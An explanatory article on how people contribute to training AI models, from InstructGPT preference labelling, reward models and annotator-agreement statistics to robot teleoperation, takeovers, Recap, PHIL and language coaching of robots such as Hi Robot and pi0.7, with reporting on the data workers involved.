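# How people work with AI models to teach robots, annotate data, label safety preferences and make images

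## What a person can contribute to a model in training

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights gradually so that the model's outputs move closer to a target. Winning at chess is an easy target to define, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, a well-folded towel or a picture that should look "a bit warmer", so people supply the target. They write instructions, record themselves doing the task, pick the better of two outputs and check one another's picks. Increasingly, they work with a second model, which drafts a label or an image for them to accept, change or reject.

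Anyone who does or evaluates this work needs to know at which step a person's judgement enters and whether the model keeps it after the session ends.

### Five kinds of contribution

InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a useful example because people contributed to nearly every stage of its training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and what it asked them to do.

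Contractors wrote some of the instructions OpenAI used for training, because its customers did not often submit any. The researchers wrote the rules for judging answers and changed them along the way. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, contractors put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore favour an answer in training and mark it down in the evaluation, so a label is hard to interpret without knowing which rules applied.

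The contractors also wrote good answers themselves. Each answer is a demonstration, which is a recording of a person doing the task, or steering a robot through it, for the model to imitate. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of any particular earlier attempt, whereas a correction improves on an imperfect one. In the taxonomy of *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a demonstration usually covers a whole episode and a correction only a few steps.

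A person can also correct a model's output or choose between several outputs, but only after the model has produced them. A choice alone, called a preference label, records which output the person preferred but not why.

When people disagree on a label, a third labeller or whoever wrote the rules may adjudicate by making a further judgement on the disputed item, which sometimes leads to a clearer rule. Adjudication is optional. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the true preference between two answers as the average label across a broad group of annotators. If 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A, the target is 0.7, and the other 30 are not considered mistaken under this definition.

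Finally, people can check the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rate their models on prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of the training data. They also brought in a separate set of labellers who had produced no training data. This kind of check doesn't change the model's weights, but it can determine which version people end up using.

### Copying demonstrations

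The following example traces how a labeller's opinion gets into a model's weights. A user asks a chatbot for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and the labeller thinks a good answer is short, concrete and free of pep talk.

The most direct way a person can teach a model is to give it examples to imitate. A labeller writes the answer she would like to see, and training software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the labeller's token more probable, usually by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that token's probability. The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the token a 10% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. The user's question doesn't count towards the penalty, because the model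 is meant to answer such questions, not write them. For a robot, the model learns to predict the person's movements from camera images.

Her judgement affects the model's weights only through the pattern of words in her demonstration. Her reason, to avoid a pep talk, is not in the data, and the model will learn it only if many other demonstrations also avoid pep talks.

A policy, the trained model that turns what a robot perceives and is told into movements, can also drift away from the demonstrations it copies. Now and then it makes a wrong move, which puts it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard result. If the learner errs with a small probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its total expected error over L steps can grow in proportion to εL².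 If the teacher instead labels the situations that the learner itself gets into, the growth falls to εL. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, these are 10 and 0.1, leaving constants aside. Lambert warns that for language models this is an analogy and not a guarantee. For robots, it is a good reason to let a person take control mid-task, when the robot is already off course.

Imitation has a more obvious limit, which is that somebody has to be able to do the thing.

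### From choices to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues studied tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. One example was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the robot could do backflips repeatedly and land upright. The researchers asked for comparisons because people were far more consistent at comparing clips than at giving absolute scores.

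Comparing two clips takes a person little effort, but the choice carries at most one bit of information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, the roboticist Bıyık points out that expressing preferences spares people the work of demonstrating but often takes many more rounds of interaction, which can itself be impractical for an ordinary user.

Nor can the choices steer a model directly in the basic method, because training requires a verdict on far more outputs than people can look at. The way round this is a reward model: a second model, which learns from preference labels to give any output a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

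P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, when A scores one point more than B, and 88% when A leads by two points. As Lambert notes, only differences matter, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A score of 4 from one reward model therefore has no meaning by itself and is not comparable with a 4 from another.

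The reward model is trained on pairs that people have judged, and its penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose it scores A one point above B. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is about 0.31 and the weights hardly change. If she chose B, the penalty is about 1.31 and they change a good deal more. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 71% when A leads by one point, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the lead.

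In the InstructGPT project, the labeller would now see four to nine of the model's answers to the career question and rank them. Four ranked answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, but the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together. If the labeller and others keep ranking the pep talks low, the reward model learns to score pep talks low.

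In the final stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them based on the labeller's earlier judgements, though she has never read these answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, none with human labels.

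Training a model to maximize the reward model's score is risky because the reward model is only an approximation, and training will favor answers that it wrongly scores highly. Tan and colleagues write the usual safeguard as an objective that takes the answer's score and subtracts a penalty for how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one from which training started. If training has made an answer eight times as likely as before, the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so a penalty coefficient of 0.1 (chosen for illustration) subtracts about 0.2 points, which the answer's score must make up for. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that trains the model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

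The penalty does not help if the labels are out of date. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the volleys went on endlessly. The labels covered only the policy's early behaviour, which had since changed. In practice, people have to keep labelling as the model changes.

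InstructGPT's labellers preferred the answers of its largest model to those of plain GPT-3, the language model OpenAI started from, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this result reflects the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

### How much labellers agree

Both routes assume that the labels contain something stable to learn. The usual evidence is how often two people give the same item the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the separate group 77.3%, rates they call quite high.

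Raw agreement overstates how reliable annotators are, because people sometimes agree by chance. The effect is worst when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 84 are safe and 4 are unsafe, and they disagree on the other 12, with each annotator alone flagging 6 as unsafe. Their raw agreement is 88%. But each annotator calls 90% of the answers safe, so if they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers.

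Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, asks how much of the possible improvement over luck the annotators achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here that is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The low figure is fair because the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 16 answers that at least one of them flagged. If safe and unsafe answers had been evenly balanced, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76, so kappas are hard to compare between datasets with very different shares of unsafe items.

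The InstructGPT figures look more modest on this scale. Two people choosing between two answers in arbitrary order would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so, assuming no ties, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 and 77.3% to roughly 0.55. Oddly, the group that had not gone through OpenAI's screening test agreed more often.

Agreement between labellers, whether or not it is corrected for chance, measures consistency, and labellers can be consistently wrong. This matters more now that models do much of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs. People verified labels in a first stage of about one million pairs, and models did all the annotation and filtering in the second, much larger stage. Lambert, in the September 2026 version of his book, estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or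 more and a model's less than a cent, though he finds that models have clearly not replaced human data altogether. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while models' labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Two copies of the same model could therefore have a very high kappa even when many of their labels are wrong.

### Feedback that lasts and feedback that does not

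The labels described so far are used to train a model's weights, but much of what people tell a model never changes them. When someone says "no, the other cup" to a robot that runs on a language model, the robot reaches for the other cup. The correction is added to the model's context, the text it processes with each new request, while the weights stay the same. According to *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), the correction has an effect only as long as it fits into the context. This is momentary feedback, and someone has to repeat it once it is no longer in the context.

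A system can partly retain what a person teaches it by keeping notes. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023) presents DROC, a system in which a language model turns a person's correction into reusable knowledge, stores it, and retrieves it when a similar task or object comes up. A robot that has been told it has only one arm can plan with one arm next time. The model's weights don't change, so the lesson is lost if the notes are deleted.

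A model retains feedback fully when developers store it and train on it. *Learning to Learn Faster* does this in a daily cycle, with corrections in context during the day and fine-tuning (further training) on the collected conversations at night. It aims to reduce the number of human inputs the robot needs before it succeeds at a new task. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has a similar aim but uses a model as the teacher. The student model uses the feedback during the conversation, and its weights are updated afterwards. In both cases, the weights are meant to retain a general ability to use corrections, though they may well not retain any single correction.

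These cases can look identical because the next output improves in each. To tell them apart, one can start a fresh session, with an empty context and no stored notes, and try the same task again. The person giving the feedback often has no say in which case applies. Ouyang and colleagues trained on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where customers saw a recurring notice that their prompts could be used for training. They did not use data from customers who ran OpenAI's models in their own products.

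## Showing a robot what to do: demonstrations and takeovers

Language models first learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. No comparable collection of recorded movements exists for robots, so robotics companies pay people to make one. These recordings have to come before any spoken teaching, because telling a robot to "pick up the cup" works only if its policy already connects those words with a grasp.

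### Remote control and head cameras

In teleoperation, a person uses controls to steer a robot through a task. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the recording as the robot's state at each moment and images from cameras, which are often mounted on the robot. From these, the policy learns to predict the operator's next movement, for instance as a set of joint angles. The data suits the robot well because it contains only movements that this robot can make.

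A 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells movement data. Sensors on his hands and arms control a pair of robot arms. He pours, checks for spills, tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He deletes any attempt in which he spills. Between runs he moves the mug and changes what else is on the counter.

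The cheaper method is to strap a phone or camera to someone's head and have them film their chores. The video shows the objects, the hands and the order of the steps, but it contains no robot movements to copy and doesn't capture the torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs. Teleoperation only partly fills this gap. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, as Potter points out, and the robot can record force only if it has sensors for it. Joyful Embodied, a company planning a round-the-clock teleoperation site in Fujian, told China Daily (2026) that its sensors would capture pressure points as well as joint movements.

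According to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, some Chinese companies pay people about 20 yuan an hour (roughly $3) to wear sensors while they tighten screws, pick fruit or fold clothes, with no robot present.

Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, CNN, April 2026) reports that people who film chores earn between $5 and $20 an hour. The real gap in cost is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a price and the second is a wage. Waste narrows the gap further. The founder of Objectways, a data annotation company, told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable, so at $20 an hour, each usable hour costs $40 before equipment and annotation (a job that captioning models can share). As Potter understands it,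 only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful too, but he gives no number.

Video seems to help despite what it lacks. Yang cites a February report by the chipmaker Nvidia, in which adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to robot training improved success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and using a syringe. She doesn't say whether that means percentage points or a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to just over 30%.

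### The people who make the recordings

Micro1, a data company in Palo Alto, had about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries when Yang wrote, who sent in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That is about 40 hours each, which fits the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. Its vice president for robotics data thinks robots will need "probably billions of hours", and one billion would take about 520 years at Micro1's monthly rate.

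Where people live affects what they earn. Some American customers want footage of American homes, because kitchens and brooms in India look different, and people who record it in the US can earn three times what a worker in India or Vietnam gets. Teleoperation, by contrast, is moving abroad. Operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston steer Tutor Intelligence's 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts. Encord's co-founder expects to move some remote work to cheaper locations once his staff know where robots tend to get stuck.

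China has gone furthest in building dedicated sites. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 40 state-owned data-collection facilities, and Yang reports plans for at least 60 training centres. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) relays an investigation by the news site Rest of World into a centre run by a Shanghai start-up, where hundreds of young workers reportedly spend their days in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons.

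Flores told the Los Angeles Times that the repetition can cause "some discomfort", though he objects to the idea that the work takes no thought. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers in India wear cameras on the job to record their movements for sale to AI companies, and that many fear surveillance, job losses and a lack of legal protection.

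Micro1 tells its contributors to film whatever they would want a robot to do for them, so they know what the footage is for. But neither Yang nor the Los Angeles Times reports whether workers find out who buys a recording, how long the buyer keeps it or whether the workers can withdraw it. Encord told the newspaper that it couldn't name most of its clients. In China, a data supplier in Dongguan told Rest of World in June 2026 that he pays factories to let workers wear the devices and promises the owners that trained robots will one day work there.

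### Why copying is not enough

A research chairman at the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that robots that fold T-shirts usually succeed 70 or 80% of the time, which is too low for his industry partners. More demonstrations of the same kind don't easily close the gap. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company's post presenting a new model, explains that it isn't hard to get half the attempts right by imitation, but it is very hard to get them all right.

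The cause is the drift described earlier, in which one small error leads to a situation that no demonstration covers. For example, if a robot making espresso grips the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a slightly wrong angle, it may struggle to fit it into the machine. The demonstrating operators presumably gripped it properly, so the policy has few examples of what to do after a bad grip. Deleting bad attempts, as Flores does, probably makes this worse, because a near-spill that the operator rescued is the sort of example the robot lacks.

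DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects examples where the robot goes wrong. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples together. This cycle repeats several times. It is awkward to use with a robot arm because people need to be moving the arm to show the correct joint movement, and are bad at naming it for a frozen moment.

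HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant by Kelly and colleagues, solves that problem by letting the expert decide when to take control (HG stands for human-gated). She watches the robot, takes over when she thinks it is going wrong, steers it back on course and returns control. The policy then learns to copy what she did during these takeovers. Her judgement determines both when she takes over and how she corrects the robot.

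### Recap: corrections and practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the technical paper behind the company's post, describe a method called Recap that combines demonstrations and takeovers with the robot's own practice. They apply it to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model of images and text that takes camera pictures and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It works as follows:

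1. The VLA trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the target task.
2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over when needed. People rate every attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combine the ratings into a verdict of success or failure.
3. A second model, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to estimate how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as very far from finished.
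4. Software uses these estimates to mark the robot's actions as positive or negative.
5. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra piece of text in its input. When the robot later works by itself, the input carries the positive mark, which steers the policy towards the kind of action that made good progress.

The mark in step 4 depends on a quantity called the advantage. If V is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, then

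advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50.

Suppose the robot has 500 steps left, and 50 steps later it has 420 left. The advantage is −420 + 500 − 50 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If it instead drops the shirt and has 600 steps left after those 50, the advantage is −150. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual system rescales the values. With a good value function, the bad grip on the portafilter is marked negative even though the problem only appears at the machine. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%.

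Software marks the expert's corrections as positive whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues admit that this isn't quite true: a takeover disrupts the task, its quality varies, and it can't improve subtle things like overall speed. They therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it might not find by itself, and rely on practice to make it faster and more consistent.

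The T-shirt and shorts task best isolates the effect of practice, because the researchers used no corrections. They collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and final throughput (successful completions per hour) was 50% higher. Corrections had also become hard to give, because the robot was approaching the speed of the person who had made the demonstrations.

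For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level after the second. For espresso and a wider range of laundry, throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The company ran these tests itself. Amin and colleagues report no comparison of the same task with and without corrections, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

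One test doesn't provide such evidence, although it seems to. The robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar always faced up, and after two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write in the main text that this took no intervention data, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for the same test.

Even when the robot practices without takeovers, people have to judge each attempt and put the shirt back for the next one. A label of success or failure is very little information about several minutes of movement, and the value function has to use it to evaluate thousands of actions.

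A human takeover from the first round still influences the final policy, because after each round the VLA and the value function restart from their pre-trained versions and train on everything collected for the task. Amin and colleagues found that restarting this way helped against drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts Recap to a humanoid robot for shops, also restarts from pre-trained versions.

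### Taking over before the mistake

If an expert takes over only after the robot makes a mistake, most of the recorded corrections are recoveries, and a policy that copies many recoveries may start performing them when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to step in earlier. In their system, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that draws the robot arm's planned path in the air in front of the arm. The plan covers the next 1.5 seconds and refreshes every half second. In one task, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot. If the path led to the pot before the gripper had the carrot, the operator held down a trigger, steered the arm to the carrot, and released the trigger once the plan looked right.

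The policy goes on planning during the takeover, although the robot no longer follows the plans. PHIL pairs each of these plans with what the arm actually did over the next 1.5 seconds from the same position, and treats the pair as a preference label in favour of the correction. The training penalty for a pair is

−log σ(β(ℓ_rejected − ℓ_corrected)),

where σ is the logistic function used for reward models, ℓ is the penalty the policy would get for imitating each movement, and β is a constant. The penalty shrinks as the correction becomes easier for the policy to imitate than the rejected plan.

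PHIL treats every plan shown while the operator holds the trigger as rejected, except the one on display when she lets go. She doesn't judge each plan individually, so a good plan that she was too busy to notice can count as rejected.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four tasks with five correction episodes per condition. Compared with HG-DAgger, it raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 70.3% for one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a pre-trained VLA. The two methods differ in both the timing of the takeovers and the training method, so the researchers separated these effects in a further test of the first type of policy, with few demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent over 25 runs each, with a plain average in the last column.

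| Training | Takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | Without preview | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | With preview | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Copying (HG-DAgger) | Mixed | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Preference pairs (PHIL) | Without preview | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Preference pairs (PHIL) | With preview | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
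| Preference pairs (PHIL) | Mixed | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Early takeovers alone barely help a policy that simply copies them, but they help a lot when the training also uses the rejected plans, as preference training does. Plain copying did almost as well, 52% against 54%, when the five episodes mixed early and ordinary takeovers. The same mixture ruined preference training. Jiang and colleagues say only that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method. A team that already has ordinary takeovers should be wary of adding them to preference pairs collected with a preview. With 25 runs, one success is worth four percentage points, so small differences on one task mean little.

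Policies trained on early takeovers did improve on the rescue problem, making about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements in a separate count over ten successful episodes per condition.

### Ten teleoperators against a model

Recordings made for one model can also teach the next. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a later Physical Intelligence model, which people can also coach in words. Its training data includes takeovers, failed attempts and recordings that the Recap-trained model made while practising. People scored the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and these labels became part of the model's input. In a laundry test, versions trained without the labels could get worse as the researchers added poorer demonstrations, while versions trained with them kept improving. Developers may therefore be right to delete every spill if the model simply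 copies demonstrations, but they may lose useful data by doing so if they could label the spills instead.

Ai and colleagues also compared the model with people at folding shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms. They had collected shirt-folding data on a light two-armed robot, but none on the UR5e, which is longer and heavier. The ten teleoperators were among the most experienced 2% at the company, with 375 hours on average. They had never folded shirts with the UR5e, and each had three trials without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model succeeded 80% of the time. On a score that gives credit for partial folds, the people got 90.9% and the model got 85.6%.

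The result is good evidence that a skill can carry over to a robot on which nobody has demonstrated it. This is useful because the UR5e is hard to steer precisely and demonstrations on it are expensive. However, a second model helped by generating pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Physical Intelligence had also collected data for other tasks on the arm, so it was unfamiliar only for folding.

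The near-tie in success rates is imprecise. With 30 human trials, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and Ai and colleagues don't give the number of trials for the model alongside the result. The 80.6% figure also can't come from 30 trials, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The study measured first attempts with clumsy controls, so it doesn't show how the model compares with operators who have practised on the UR5e, or with someone folding a shirt by hand.

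## Coaching a robot in words

Language coaching means guiding a robot through a task one spoken or typed step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato". A person can do this with only a microphone, without the controls and practice needed to take over the robot. It works only for movements the robot has already learned. The coach supplies the order of the steps and, when something goes wrong, tells the robot how to recover.

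### From a sentence to a movement

A VLA can usually carry out a short command such as "pick up the cup", but longer requests cause trouble. In *Hi Robot* (2025), Shi, Ichter and colleagues, mostly at Physical Intelligence, report that a VLA working alone often cleared the whole table when asked to clear only the yellowish things.

Their system therefore uses two policies. The high-level policy takes in the camera images and the user's request, and puts the next short command into words. The low-level policy, a VLA, turns that command into movement. Suppose the robot is clearing a table and picks up a bowl to throw it away:

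1. The user says "that's not trash", and speech-recognition software turns the remark into text.
2. The high-level policy runs immediately. When nobody speaks, it runs once a second.
3. The camera images show a bowl in the gripper, so the policy can connect "that" with the bowl. It outputs a command along the lines of "put down the bowl", sometimes with a reply for the robot to speak aloud.
4. The low-level policy receives the command, the images and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short stretch of movement. It never receives the user's own sentence.
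5. Once the robot has dealt with the remark, the user can signal that it should return to the original request.

The one-second rule is crude compared with detecting when the robot has finished a command and only then choosing the next one, but Shi and colleagues found that it worked well. Its weakness is that the high-level policy receives no signal of whether a command succeeded and can only infer this from the next images.

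### Conversations that never took place

The high-level policy needs training examples that pair a scene and a user's remark with the right command. Shi and colleagues had recordings of teleoperated tasks but no large collection of people talking to robots while they work, so they made one by working backwards from the recordings.

The researchers cut each recording into skills that mostly last one to three seconds and labelled each one, for instance "pick up one piece of lettuce". They then gave a large model of images and text the camera images, the label and the labels of the earlier skills in the recording, and asked it to write what a user might have said just before the skill and how the robot would reply. For the lettuce, the user might say "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The researchers also specified kinds of remark so that the data would include prohibitions, changes of mind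 and constraints. In one example, the user is lactose intolerant, and the robot replies that it will leave out the cheese.

Much of the "human" side of the dialogue in training is therefore synthetic. People contribute their judgement through the demonstrations and skill labels, while a model connects remarks to skills. If the model's dialogue misrepresents what people mean by "leave it alone", the robot will probably learn the same error. A real user's "that's not trash" gives the robot feedback in the moment but doesn't correct what it learned, because the training data contains only labelled skills and invented dialogue.

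Without the invented remarks, the high-level policy ignored corrections and put pickles in sandwiches when the user had ruled them out. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per method on each of three tasks: clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries from a shelf. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running marked whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's average score was over 40% higher than that of a version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the high-level policy (the researchers don't say whether they mean percentage points). GPT-4o had no training on the robot's data and once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". It dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with a current model.

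In the most informative comparison, an expert replaced the high-level policy and typed the commands she thought most likely to work. The low-level policy carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the system's remaining failures came from choosing the wrong command rather than from clumsy movement. The blind scoring makes the result more credible, but the team that wrote the instructions for inventing remarks also chose the test requests, so the requests may resemble the invented remarks.

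### Corrections that the robot keeps

An earlier system, YAY Robot, did train on what real people told the robot. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built it at Stanford and Berkeley for a pair of inexpensive robot arms and describe it in *Yell At Your Robot*.

Its operators label their demonstrations while they make them. An operator says what she is about to do, such as "pick up the bag", and then steers the robot's arms to do it. She presses one foot pedal to mark a new instruction and another to mark a correction. Software can then delete the part of the recording just before each correction, which probably contains the mistake. Otherwise, a policy trained on the recording may learn to make the mistake and then recover from it.

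When the robot works by itself, its high-level policy picks a command every four seconds, about the average length of a skill. If the gripper is about to miss, the person watching says "stop" and then gives a correction such as "move a bit to the left". Her command goes straight to the low-level policy, replacing the high-level policy's choice. Software saves her words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before she spoke, to allow for her reaction time.

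The researchers then retrain the high-level policy on the original data and the new corrections, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. They repeat this cycle several times. The method is HG-DAgger with corrections given as sentences instead of joint movements.

Before this training, the high-level policy rarely issued corrections, although its data contained them. Afterwards, it sent the low-level policy corrections such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or to "wiggle" an object that had caught on the bag.

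The researchers ran 20 trials per condition on three tasks that need both arms. The table shows the original success rates in per cent and the gains in percentage points. Each gain is a range across the stages of the task.

| Task | Before any corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | One item 65, two items 20, three items 0 | 25–50 | 20–45 |
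| Making trail mix | One ingredient 55, two 35, three 20 | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | Plate and sponge in hand 85, plate clean 60 | 15–25 | 15–25 |

After training, the robot kept much of the benefit of coaching even without a coach. Shi and colleagues put the gain at 20% over the original policy, or about four more successes in 20 trials, with no additional teleoperation.

The original policy never packed all three items, and coaching raised its success rate by at most 50 percentage points, so the robot still failed at least half the time with a person guiding it. Squeezing a tape holder into a small plastic bag with about two millimetres to spare is hard for these arms, however good the instructions. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy. The expert in Hi Robot was nearly flawless, but that system had a newer low-level policy and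 different tasks.

### A larger vocabulary for the low-level policy

A low-level policy can also fail to follow a coach's instruction because it hasn't learned to connect the words with a movement it can already make. Robot recordings often have one label for the whole task, such as "put the carrot on the towel". A policy trained with that label learns to reach, grasp and move right, but doesn't learn which words describe each movement.

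In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use models to add the missing words to existing recordings. Some models find the objects and track the gripper, then Google's Gemini 2.0 splits each task into subtasks and describes each subtask in several ways. The same second of movement might be described as "reach for the carrot", "move right and down" or an instruction to go to a particular point in the camera image. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and almost two million commands, roughly 50 per original label. During training, they replace the usual label with one of these commands, chosen at random.

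Giving an object's position in the image helps when a policy doesn't reliably recognize the object by name. For example, a policy that confuses a banana with a yellow toy duck nearby may still go to the right place if the command gives the banana's position. Chen and colleagues report that high-level models controlled this policy better than they controlled earlier ones, but that the best style of command depends heavily on the task. They consider human labels the gold standard for quality, but used models because labelling by hand at this scale would cost too much. As in Hi Robot, models wrote most of the language that accompanied the movements people supplied.

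### Teaching π0.7 to use an air fryer

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7, the model from the shirt-folding comparison with teleoperators, on detailed descriptions of short segments as well as on whole tasks. This lets people coach the robot through a task for which the company collected no demonstrations. The best-documented example is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer.

Ai and colleagues describe an attempt in which the robot received only the overall instruction to load the sweet potato. After a few false starts, it completed part of the task but didn't finish.

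A coach then divided the task into five commands: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in and close the air fryer. The low-level policy received each command together with the overall task. In some runs it also received generated pictures of the next goal, as in the shirt-folding test. The image generator redrew them whenever the command changed or four seconds had passed. With this coaching, the robot did the task much better.

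So that the robot would not need the coach again, Ai and colleagues used the recorded commands to train a copy of π0.7 as a high-level policy. Each training example pairs the camera images, the overall task and the commands so far with a target, which is the coach's next command. For example, when the images show an open, empty air fryer and the last command was to open it, the target is the command to pick up the sweet potato. The past commands are useful because a closed air fryer looks much the same at the start and end of the task.

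In the autonomous run, this high-level policy takes the coach's place. It has learned which step comes next and when to move on. Training on the coaching data doesn't change the low-level policy, so this kind of coaching won't improve a robot's poor grip.

Ai and colleagues did the same for four other tasks: unloading the air fryer, toasting a bagel, scooping rice into a cooker and moving food from a microwave to a fridge. They report that the autonomous runs roughly matched the coached ones on all five tasks, but they show the scores only in a bar chart. The scores also measure progress rather than success. Loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the door, so a robot that leaves the door open still gets 75%. Across all its tests, the company puts success rates at 60 to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations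 of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks.

Two missing numbers make it hard to judge how efficient coaching is. Ai and colleagues say they coached the robot "multiple times", but not how many coached runs the high-level policy trained on. They also compare coached runs with autonomous runs, and π0.7 with its predecessors. But they give no score for uncoached attempts at the air fryer, so readers can see that coaching helped but not how much.

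How well coaching works depends heavily on the low-level policy. The same style of coaching achieved very little with the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6, which generally couldn't follow the commands well enough.

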